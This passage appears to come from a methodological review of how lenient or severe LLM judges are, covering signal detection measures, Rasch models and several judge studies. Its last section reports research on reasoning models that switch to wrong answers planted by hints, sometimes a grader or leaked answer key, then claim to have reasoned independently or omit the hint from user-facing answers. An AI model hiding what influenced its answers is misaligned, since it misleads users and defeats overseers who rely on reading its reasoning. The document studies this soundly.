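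The assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, yes-or-no verdicts alone can't test it. If the evidence for good items has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and A and B still see the same evidence, the formula gives A a d′ of 1.50 and B a d′ of 1.83. A difference only in threshold then looks partly like a difference in ability.

Graded ratings can show whether the spreads are equal. Treating each possible mark as a threshold gives a series of hit and false-alarm rates, which trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Two judges that differ only in threshold sit at different points on the same curve. If we plot z(H) against z(F), equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a wider spread for good items gives a shallower line. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used the probability that three language models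 assigned to their own answers as evidence that the answers were correct, and found a slope below 1 in all 42 conditions. These models were answering questions, not judging, but the result is a reason to check whether the spreads are equal for LLM judges.

Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, works like a threshold. Changing the temperature shifted both the criterion and the model's measured ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting it is therefore unlikely to change only how strict an LLM judge is.

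The formulas give no finite value when a judge passes every good item or fails every bad one, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items in each class. The result then depends on the sample size. A judge that passes all 50 good items gets a z(H) of 2.33, and one that passes all 500 gets 3.09. If both have the same false-alarm rate, the second judge's criterion c is 0.38 lower only because it judged more items.

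### Graded scores and many judges

Many evaluations ask several judges for marks on several lines of a rubric. The usual model for such data is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It gives the log-odds that a judge awards mark k and not the mark just below it:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* for summaries of news articles, which humans and LLM judges marked from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In their setting the terms are:

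- θ, the quality of the summary
- δ, the difficulty of the rubric line, which is higher for a line on which good marks are harder to get (such lines are often called criteria, in a different sense from the signal detection criterion)
- λ, the severity of the judge
- τₖ, the difficulty of the step from mark k − 1 to mark k

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. A judge one logit more lenient than another has 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher mark on every item. This changes the probability most for borderline items. On a pass-or-fail question, if the stricter judge passes an item 50% of the time, the more lenient one passes it 73% of the time, but a 95% pass rate rises only to 98%.

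The model assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent once the item's quality is known. With two judges and a yes-or-no verdict, the odds that a disputed item falls in cell b rather than cell c are then e^(λ_B − λ_A), whatever the item's quality, so ln(b/c) estimates the gap in severity. Young's "grader" hints, with 313 items in cell b and 230 in cell c, give a gap of 0.31 logits, and the "unethical" hints, with 432 and 141, give 1.12.

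A gap in logits depends on both the distance between two thresholds and how much the judges' verdicts vary for other reasons. The less they vary for other reasons, the larger the gap for the same difference in threshold. In the worked example, the thresholds are always one standard deviation apart, but the estimated gap is 1.83 logits when the judges' evidence is independent (288 and 46), 2.57 when it is partly shared (262 and 20), and infinite when it is identical (242 and 0).

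Noise can create a gap between two judges' estimated leniency even when neither leans towards yes or no. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the basic model assumes equally consistent raters, which may be unrealistic. That assumption fails for the two noisy judges in the previous section. At a base rate of 5%, their disputed cells were 940 and 220, so the model would rate the less accurate judge as 1.45 logits more inclined to say yes. At a base rate of 95%, it would rate the same judge as 1.45 logits less inclined to say yes. Generalised versions of the model allow each judge to have a different level of consistency. Other versions add a term for each pairing of judge and rubric line, which helps to detect differences in definition.

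The basic model also gives each judge a single severity for the whole data set, although *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a rater's severity can drift over time and needs monitoring.

The zero point of the severity scale is a choice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of LLM essay graders, Sunkavalli (2026) set it at the pooled human score. Moving it to the average of the LLM judges left their order and spacing unchanged. We can therefore compare judges' leniency without a human reference, but we need one to claim that a judge is too lenient. Correlation with human scores can't support that claim, because adding 100 points to every score a judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged.

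Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tie the scale more closely to human ratings in *Rating the Raters*. They first use human annotations to estimate how hateful each social media comment is and how difficult each survey question is. They then hold those values fixed and estimate the severity of the LLM raters on the human scale. Higher ratings in their data mean more hateful comments, so a "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful and is therefore lenient towards the person who wrote it.

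### Six measures of leniency

Researchers use at least six quantities to describe how lenient a judge is, including severity in logits and criterion c. Four others are the probability of a yes when the judge is unsure, the gap between sensitivity and specificity, the share of errors that are false positives, and how far the judge's average score exceeds the reference.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) define the probability of yes when unsure in *Judging the Judges*, a study of LLM judges that mark answers to trivia questions. They assume that a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, regardless of the answer. Sensitivity and specificity (Se and Sp) are then

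Se = P_c + (1 − P_c) · P₊

Sp = P_c + (1 − P_c) · (1 − P₊)

Adding the two equations gives P_c = Se + Sp − 1, a quantity known in medicine as Youden's index. Putting that back into the second equation gives

P₊ = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

Lee and colleagues give the same formula for the crossover point, the base rate at which a judge's errors cancel. The two are equal because a judge that guesses yes 82% of the time leaves the overall yes rate unchanged when 82% of the items are truly positive.

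Thakur and colleagues model a judge as getting some items right and effectively tossing a weighted coin on the rest. Signal detection theory places every item on a continuous scale of evidence. The same change in a judge can look different under the two models. If judge A in the worked example became stricter by moving its threshold from 0.5 to the midpoint of 1, its d′ would stay at 2, but P_c would rise from 0.62 to 0.68, as if the judge had become more competent.

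The probability of yes when unsure, the gap between sensitivity and specificity, and criterion c always agree on the direction of a lean. Each of them indicates leniency exactly when sensitivity is higher than specificity. The share of errors that are false positives and the average excess over the reference also depend on the base rate, so they can give the opposite answer for the same judge. The table shows this for three invented judges:

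| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | Base rate | Yes when unsure | Sensitivity minus specificity | Errors that are false positives | Yes rate minus true rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (90%, 90%) | 10% | 0.50 | 0 points | 90% | +8.0 points | 0.00 |
| D (90%, 90%) | 90% | 0.50 | 0 points | 10% | −8.0 points | 0.00 |
| E (99%, 95%) | 50% | 0.83 | +4 points | 83% | +2.0 points | −0.34 |
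| E (99%, 95%) | 90% | 0.83 | +4 points | 36% | −0.4 points | −0.34 |
| F (80%, 60%) | 50% | 0.67 | +20 points | 67% | +10.0 points | −0.29 |

Judge D leans towards neither yes nor no, yet among 1,000 items of which 10% are good, it wrongly passes 90 bad items and wrongly fails 10 good ones. If 90% are good, it wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 90. When a paper reports that most of a judge's errors are false positives, the reason may therefore be the mix of items in the test set. Judge E does lean towards yes, but on the test set with mostly good items it produces more false negatives than false positives and slightly understates the share of good items.

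Judges E and F show that even measures with the same sign can rank judges differently. F is much more lenient than E by the gap between sensitivity and specificity, but E is more lenient by criterion c and the probability of yes when unsure. F makes far more errors of both kinds, which leaves room for a large gap, while E's few errors are more lopsided. The probability of yes when unsure is a ratio of error rates and doesn't reflect their size, so for a very accurate judge it can depend on only a few mistakes.

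When scores are graded, the average excess over the reference depends on the test set in the same way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), an LLM judge checked short answers for ten required elements each. The judge credited 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, and its average score was 0.46 elements too high. The answers contained about five and a half of the ten elements on average. If they had contained eight, the same error rates would have made the average only about 0.2 too high, because the judge would have had fewer absent elements to credit by mistake.

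The average excess directly measures how far a published score is inflated, if it is calculated on the same items as the score. Sensitivity and specificity are better for judging whether the judge itself is lenient or severe, and a reader can use them to calculate P₊, d′ and criterion c. Without reference labels, the only one of these measures available is severity relative to the other judges, which can't show whose threshold is right.

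## What studies have found about lenient LLM judges

Studies from 2024 and 2025 mostly found that LLM judges pass too much. More recent studies have also found severe judges, and equally accurate judges, some of which err mostly by passing bad work and others by failing good work. In this section, a "yes" means the work passes, so a false positive is bad work that a judge passes and a false negative is good work that it fails.

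### Wrong answers that judges pass

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested LLM judges on a task where people rarely disagree. Nine language models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with reference answers. Eleven LLM judges and two text-matching rules marked the answers correct or incorrect. Three people marked a sample of 1,200 answers and agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so unreliable human labels explain little of the judges' error.

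For ten of the eleven LLM judges, the estimated probability of answering yes when unsure was between 0.69 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.99 (Llama-2 70B). For JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, it was 0.19. That figure doesn't fit the scores in the same paper. Humans passed 69.75% of the answers. A judge with JudgeLM's estimates would pass about 54%, but JudgeLM passed 74.5% and scored eight of the nine models higher than the humans did. Using 0.81 (one minus 0.19) instead would give 73%, so the published figure may be the probability of answering no. The other estimates are also rough. They predict the average scores from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B to within about a percentage point, but the predicted scores for Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B are 12 to 13 points too low.

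Thakur and colleagues also report that their best judges tended to make more false negatives than false positives, which seems odd for judges that lean towards yes. The share of answers that are correct can explain this. In their model, P₊ is the probability that a judge marks an answer correct when unsure. The two kinds of error cancel when the share of correct answers equals P₊, and false negatives outnumber false positives when the share is higher. GPT-4 Turbo's P₊ of 0.69 is just below the 69.75% of answers that were correct, and its average score was about one point lower than the humans'. The explanation doesn't work for Llama-3 70B, which has a P₊ of 0.90. Its average score was 2.7 points higher than the humans', so it must have made more false positives than false negatives.

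The leniency was concentrated in under-specified answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers from one of the nine models by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones. For Llama-3 70B the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. In the paper's example, the question asks for five Tudor monarchs, and the under-specified answer ends with "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify them. Human markers had written guidelines to reject such answers, but in the basic prompt the judges were asked only whether the response was correct, given the references. Some of this leniency may come from the missing rule, although a longer prompt that included it raised the best judges' agreement with humans only slightly.

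Weaker judges also passed answers that made no sense. Llama-2 70B passed many replies that were only "Yes" or "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suggest that the model may have been grading one of the reference answers instead of the reply.

Even so, crude judges that were consistently too strict or too lenient ranked the nine models well. One of the text-matching rules passes any answer that contains a reference answer word for word. Its scores were about 15 points lower than the humans' on average, while those from Mistral 7B, a small LLM judge, were about 10 points higher. Their rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 and better than Llama-3 70B's 0.93. The models were fairly easy to rank, since their human scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%.

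### How high accuracy hid low specificity

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found much stronger leniency on a harder task. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25% against those labels.

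Plain accuracy did not reveal this leniency because only 453 of the 5,973 labelled pieces of feedback (7.6%) were invalid. A judge with exactly 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would pass 340 of those 453 and still be 90.6% accurate. A program that passed everything would be 92.4% accurate. The judge's estimate of the share of valid feedback would also be close, at 94.4% compared with the true 92.4%. If half the feedback had been invalid, the same judge would have estimated the valid share at 85.5%.

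Low specificity can come from weak ability as well as from a low threshold. Under the equal-spread signal detection model, the judge in this calculation has a d′ of only 1.08 and a criterion c of −1.21. With a neutral threshold it would get about 70% of both the valid and the invalid feedback right, so changing the threshold alone could not make it a good judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity of the fourteen, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%, which give a d′ of 1.07 and a criterion c of −0.45. It was apparently no better than the judge in the calculation at telling valid feedback from invalid, and passed less of both because its threshold was higher. Its plain accuracy would be about 82%, so a team that chose its judge by accuracy would probably reject it.

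The judges also missed many of the same faults. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all fourteen. If each judge had independently missed 75% of it, about 2% would have got past all fourteen. Jain and colleagues point out that checking feedback means working out what the student intended, what the code does, and whether both the diagnosis and the proposed fix are right. Some faults may have been too hard for any of these models to find.

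Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias" and go on to correct the scores with a minority veto and a regression. The term describes the pattern without explaining its cause. Not every judge overestimated quality, and the largest error by a single judge was an underestimate. That judge rated 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid.

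The study covers one kind of task, and its prompt may have encouraged leniency. The prompt describes the feedback as a teaching assistant's work, and the first verdict in its worked example is "valid", although the prompt also includes a warning that the feedback may be invalid. Jain and colleagues did not test other wordings.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the most systematic test of judge design so far, tested 60 designs by combining ten newer reasoning models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge was given the reference answers and marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and was never below 92.7%.

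Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives. This share depends on how many answers are correct, but all 60 designs graded the same answers, so differences between designs come from the judges. The prompt had a large effect. The error counts below are calculated from the paper's totals, and each row covers about 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Errors that are false positives |
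|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The detailed prompt produced a quarter fewer false positives than the minimal prompt but three times as many false negatives, making the judge stricter and slightly less accurate. Nine of the ten models became stricter, but by very different amounts. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of errors that were false positives fell from 64% to 14%, while for Gemini 3.7 Flash it stayed at about 97%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

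The choice of model mattered even more. Over the whole test, the share of errors that were false positives ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models differed most on 124 items where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, gave the same verdict. On these items, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b was a false negative, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false positive.

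Some of these extreme figures rest on very few errors. On the 124 items, GPT-5.5 made five errors and Kimi K3 made four, which is too few to establish a lean in either model. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra (57 errors) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (27) are more convincing, although several of a model's errors can come from one item that it marked six times.

A more serious limit is that the judges helped to set the labels. When at least 90% of the designs agreed, their majority verdict was used as the correct label, and people resolved only the other 47 items. Each model accounts for six of the 60 designs, or 10%, so a model that was right when the other nine were wrong would be counted as wrong in all six. On the 429 items with a unanimous verdict, no judge could be counted as wrong. The study can show that one judge is more lenient than the others, but it can't detect leniency that they all share.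 Jain and colleagues' judges shared a good deal of leniency, although shared mistakes are probably rarer when the judge has a reference answer.

The 47 items that people resolved accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. At least 60% of every model's errors on these items were false positives, but this is not good evidence of general leniency, because most of the answers were wrong. With the short prompt, Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 64 false positives in two passes through the 47 items, so at least 32 of the answers must have been incorrect. If a judge erred equally often on right and wrong answers, at least 68% of its errors would therefore be false positives. Four of the ten models had a lower share, so on the hardest items they leaned towards rejecting answers, if anything.

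Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient because it favours answers from a model by the same developer. All 600 answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the data can't show whether the judge has this preference or is lenient towards answers in general. Having it mark answers from another developer's model would help to settle the question.

### Large gaps with no agreed zero

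Judges can differ greatly in leniency even when each decision is narrow. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft asked AI systems 120 professional questions about business documents. Experts had broken the ideal answers into 5,414 short claims, and three LLM judges decided whether each response stated each claim. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%.

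Claude and Gemini gave different verdicts on 22.1% of the claims, and Claude's pass rate was 21.8 percentage points higher, so almost every disputed claim was one that Claude passed and Gemini failed. The gap in pass rates is larger than the 13.6 points between the best and worst systems on the benchmark's main ranking. It is also too large to be random variation, since grading the same responses again typically changed the panel's score by less than 0.2 points.

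The benchmark uses the majority verdict of the three judges, which Shaik and colleagues say reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness. But because the verdicts are nested, the majority verdict is nearly always that of the middle judge, GPT-5.4. The three systems' panel scores average 54.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's pass rate. The vote therefore removes the most lenient and most severe thresholds, but the benchmark still depends on one model's threshold.

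Shaik and colleagues describe Gemini as applying stricter pass criteria. Without human labels for the verdicts, nobody can tell whether Gemini is too strict or Claude too lenient. The judges may also differ on what counts as stating a claim, for example whether implying it is enough.

Sunkavalli compared twelve LLM judges from four providers against human scores in a pre-registered audit. The judges marked each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. The other ten judges were also harsher than the humans. The judges' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so the 219-point spread in severity could hardly be detected from them.

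The Portuguese reference scores came from online practice platforms, with no record of who marked each essay. Better evidence of severity comes from 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. All eleven LLM judges still available were harsher than the human markers, by an average of 12% to 31% of the score range. The two human markers' averages differed by about 1%.

Severity this large matters wherever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed by the human reference but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite graded them.

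On some tasks, the same judge can be lenient towards weak work and severe towards strong work, so a single severity figure can still mislead. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores were 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores can produce some of this pattern, because an essay with an unusually low mark often deserved a better one. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the check on the English essays, using one person's marks to group them and the other person's to compare with the judges' scores. The pattern held for two of the four essay sets, disappeared for one and reversed for the other.

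Model updates changed severity in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. Rewording the rubric largely preserved the judges' order of severity in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56). Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved average scores by no more than 9 points.

Sunkavalli worked alone and ran every model through one hosting platform, so what looks like a change in a model could partly be a change in how the platform ran it. The judges also had to reply within 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), which left no room to reason before giving a score.

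### When an account of the work makes judges severe

A judge's severity can also depend on what accompanies the work. AI agents often supply a trace, an account of the steps they say they took. Chen and colleagues found that a confident trace made judges less lenient.

Chen and colleagues had five LLM judges review an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with several requirements, such as a low price and good service. In each task, the assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that broke exactly one. When a restaurant broke a requirement, the judges could always see a customer review that showed it. The researchers kept the recommendations and the text of the reviews the same, but varied the trace and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant. Every judge saw each recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, with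 a longer account that covered each requirement, and with the longer account plus a claim to have double-checked one requirement. For the faulty recommendations, that claim was false.

The judges caught over 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of trace detail. Longer traces mainly led them to reject more good recommendations, from 39% with no trace to 60% with either of the two longest. This rate varied widely by model, rising from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. For two Claude Opus models, it started at 22% and 26% and rose by only 8 and 11 points, increases that could be due to chance.

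Part of the problem was how the evidence was displayed. These rejection rates come from the half of the trials in which the reviews did not name the restaurant, and about 60% of the judges' explanations for wrong rejections in those trials mentioned the missing names. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Even with names added, longer traces led to more wrong rejections, with Qwen3-Next-80B's rate rising from 25% to 65%. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the judge's stated reason was that no review confirmed a particular requirement.

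Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a change in threshold with no loss of ability. The threshold probably moved, but the evidence about ability is weak, because the judges missed so few faults that a moderate loss would have been hard to detect. The cause of the shift is also uncertain, because traces with more claims of checking were also longer. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to the claims, partly because the longest trace was no worse than the second longest. A long trace without such claims would be a cleaner test.

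### Is leniency a general trait?

The essay and restaurant studies suggest that LLM judges are not lenient by nature, since naturally lenient judges should be lenient on most tasks. In the essay audit, almost every judge was harsher than the human reference. In the restaurant study, when the reviews were unlabelled, the five judges rejected 39% of good recommendations and accepted only 1.4% of bad ones, even with no trace.

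Three of the studies used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. It was the most lenient of the three judges of business answers, and one of the two judges least likely to reject good work on the restaurant tasks. On the Portuguese essays, it was the third most severe of twelve judges, and its scores averaged 147 points below the human reference. These ranks can't be put on one scale because the comparison groups differ, but they don't suggest that the model has a fixed level of leniency.

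Models from the same developer aren't consistently lenient or strict either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge of programming feedback, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest of the three judges of business answers, but its Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient of the ten judges that marked exam answers.

The best evidence for a stable trait comes from another part of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, in which the same ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Each model tended to give either high or low ratings on both. Since a high toxicity rating is harsh towards the writer and a high sentiment rating is not, this suggests that some models use higher numbers rather than being more lenient. The average bias was small, at 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

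Leniency probably has several causes. A judge may pass bad work because it doesn't find the fault. This fits the programming study, in which all fourteen judges missed many of the same faults, and the quiz study, in which judges caught wrong names far more often than missing details. But failing to find faults leads to leniency only if the judge passes work when it is unsure. The restaurant judges often did the opposite and marked a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it.

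The instructions may explain some of this difference. The restaurant prompt included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify claims before deciding. The programming prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's. Neither study varied this part of its prompt, and the tasks and models also differed, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving the same judges the same work and changing only whether the instructions are to look for faults or to confirm that each requirement is met.

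Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed the prompt while keeping the models and answers the same, and found direct evidence that more detailed instructions can make judges stricter. Their detailed prompt added several things at once, including rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The prompt may have raised the judges' threshold or changed what they counted as a correct answer.

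## When two judges measure different things

Two judges with different definitions can disagree about an item even when each applies its own definition correctly. The direction of their disagreement depends on how the definitions overlap and on which items the judges receive.

### Nested and overlapping definitions

Suppose a crate of 1,000 apples contains 100 with bruises and 60 with insect marks, including 20 with both. One inspector marks an apple as damaged if it has either fault, and another only if it has a bruise. If neither makes a mistake, the broad inspector marks 140 apples and the narrow one marks 100. They disagree only about the 40 apples with insect marks but no bruise, all of which the broad inspector marks. If the broad inspector is judge A, cell b is 40 and cell c is zero.

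Now suppose one inspector counts only bruises and the other counts only insect marks. Their definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. The bruise inspector alone marks 80 apples and the insect inspector alone marks 40, so the disagreement runs in both directions.

One definition often nests inside another because of how a rubric combines its rules. When work must meet every requirement to pass, adding a requirement can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. When a judge says yes if it finds any of several signs, adding a sign can only turn a no into a yes. The old and new versions of such a rubric will therefore disagree in only one direction, as long as the judge applies the shared rules the same way both times.

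The counts alone don't show whether one definition contains the other, partly because they also depend on the items. In another orchard, insects might mostly attack bruised fruit, so that only 22 apples have insect marks and 20 of those are also bruised. If 100 apples are bruised, as before, the bruise inspector alone would mark 80 apples and the insect inspector alone would mark 2, although neither has changed definition. Mistakes also change the counts. If the broad inspector in the first crate misses 5% of the damaged apples, the narrow inspector alone will mark about 5 bruised ones, so cell c is no longer zero.

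Judges with different definitions can disagree about obvious cases. An inspector with a high threshold for bruises will flag an apple once the bruise is large enough, but one who counts only bruises will ignore even the most conspicuous insect damage. With abstract properties, it is harder to tell a different definition from a different threshold. If one judge accepts any reference to a source as an acknowledgement and another requires the writer to admit relying on it, we could say the second judge has a narrower definition or a higher threshold.

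### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young's split of 883 to 2 comes from a disagreement of this kind. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the experiment behind it. Twelve openly available reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The judges marked five kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B.
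- Consistency: the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags attached to the question contain an answer key that lists B.
- Grader: the automated grading system expects B.
- Unethical: someone with unauthorised access to the answer key found that the answer is B.

In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge answers yes if it finds that the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. This matters for safety because some researchers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, which is less useful if the reasoning leaves out what influenced the answer.

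One judge is a pipeline that first searches the reasoning for 38 patterns, such as phrases about what a professor believes, and counts any match as a yes. If nothing matches, three LLMs vote on whether the reasoning depends on the hint. The other judge is Claude Sonnet 4, which read all 10,276 cases. Overall, the pipeline's yes rate was 82.6% and Sonnet's was 69.7%, but the gap varied widely between hints.

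| Hint type | Both yes | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Both no | Quantity disagreement | Allocation disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 43.3% | 0.2% |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 33.1% | 16.0% |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 9.5% | 19.7% |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 9.0% | 8.7% |

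The last two columns separate the one-sided surplus from the disagreement that cancels out. For sycophancy hints, the surplus is 43.3 percentage points and only 0.2 points cancel. Metadata hints are the only type for which Sonnet returned yes more often than the pipeline.

Young attributes the pattern to a difference in definition. The pipeline's search patterns detect whether the reasoning *mentions* the hint, while Sonnet judges whether the answer *depends* on it. In one example, a model writes "The professor suggested answer B", then describes a careful analysis of the chemistry and concludes "I also arrive at B". The pipeline's verdict is yes because the mention of the professor matches a search pattern, but Sonnet's is no because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for the answer. Consistency hints produce similar cases, in which a model notes its earlier answer and then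 claims to solve the problem from scratch.

Young considers both readings defensible. A supervisor who wants to know what information the model received may be satisfied with a mention of the hint. But each of these models had switched to a wrong answer from the hint, so a claim to have reached that answer independently is probably often false. For someone checking whether the model gives its real reasons, a mention followed by such a claim is a failure.

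The choice of judge also changes which model looks most open about the hints. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pipeline, with a yes rate of 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings correlate at 0.67, though with only twelve models the 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen's fall reflects the kind of hint it received. Sonnet judged that Qwen acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the sycophancy hints.

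What a judge measures also depends on which text it reads. In the companion study, Young ran a simpler keyword search separately on the models' private reasoning and on the answers they showed to users. On average, about 87.5% of the private reasoning contained a keyword for the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If one judge read that model's reasoning and another read its answers, they would disagree in 93% of cases, always in the same direction, even with identical keyword lists.

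Differences like these make figures from separate papers hard to compare. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young later found 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with the pipeline. Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The data can't show how much each contributed.

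### How well the explanation fits the counts

A single difference in threshold can't explain all the results. If the judges shared a definition and saw the same evidence, and the pipeline only had a lower threshold, it would return yes at least as often as Sonnet for every kind of hint. But for the metadata hints, Sonnet alone returned yes in 297 cases and the pipeline alone in 151. McNemar's statistic for that split is 47.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sonnet also returned yes more often for OLMo-3.1-32B, by 9.1 points.

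The difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it explains the sycophancy hints better. Reasoning that openly relies on a professor's opinion will nearly always mention the professor, so nearly every case that meets the narrow definition should also meet the broad one. The overall figures also support Young's account of what the pipeline does. Pattern matches alone produced a yes in 74.4% of all cases, so the LLM panel added only about 840 of the pipeline's 8,485 yes verdicts. At least 1,200 of the 2,046 cases that only the pipeline accepted must therefore have contained a matching phrase. It isn't clear how many of those were sycophancy cases, because the published breakdown of matches by hint type implies an overall match rate of 81.9% instead of 74.4%.

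The split of 883 to 2 is weaker evidence of nesting than it looks. The pipeline rejected only 56 of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, so cell c could not have exceeded 56. If the same number of yes verdicts from Sonnet had been spread at random across the cases, the expected split would still have been about 911 to 30. Sonnet accepted 4% of the cases that the pipeline rejected (2 of 56) and 55% of those that the pipeline accepted. This difference is better evidence and does suggest nesting, but it rests on only 56 rejected cases.

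For the other hints, Sonnet's yes verdicts are poorly nested within the pipeline's. Among cases the pipeline rejected, Sonnet's yes rate was 25% for consistency hints, 38% for unethical hints, 42% for grader hints and 49% for metadata hints. If the pipeline detected every mention, and dependence always involved a mention, these rates would be close to zero.

One possible reason is that the patterns miss some wordings. A sycophancy hint has an obvious keyword, "professor", but a model can refer to an answer key or a grading system in many ways. In Young's metadata example, a model writes that answer D seems "most consistent with the expected format". This matches no pattern, but Sonnet treats "expected format" as an implicit reference to the hint. If this example is typical, the pipeline would miss many acknowledgements of metadata hints, and the two judges could disagree even if they shared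 a definition.

The example also fits badly with the idea that Sonnet applies the stricter standard. The phrase "expected format" only vaguely alludes to the hint, so a judge that counts it as proof of dependence is accepting weak evidence. Sonnet may be strict when a model names a hint and then claims to have worked independently, but lenient when a model only alludes to one.

Missed wording can't be the whole explanation either, because the pipeline has a second stage. Every case with no pattern match went to the three LLMs, and Young gave them the same prompt as Sonnet, which was to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing". The pipeline rejected a case only if at least two of the three answered no. So in all 722 cases that only Sonnet accepted, most of the panel disagreed with Sonnet on the same question. About 2,630 cases reached the panel, so LLM judges with the same written definition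 reached opposite verdicts on at least 27% of them.

The panel may also have seen less of the text. It received at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, roughly 1,000 tokens, and Young describes no such limit for Sonnet. OLMo-3.1-32B's reasoning has a median length of 3,290 tokens, so the panel could have missed later acknowledgements, which would help explain why Sonnet found acknowledgements more often for that model. However, the smaller OLMo-3-7B produces even longer reasoning, and the pipeline found acknowledgements far more often than Sonnet did for that model (80.2% to 56.9%).

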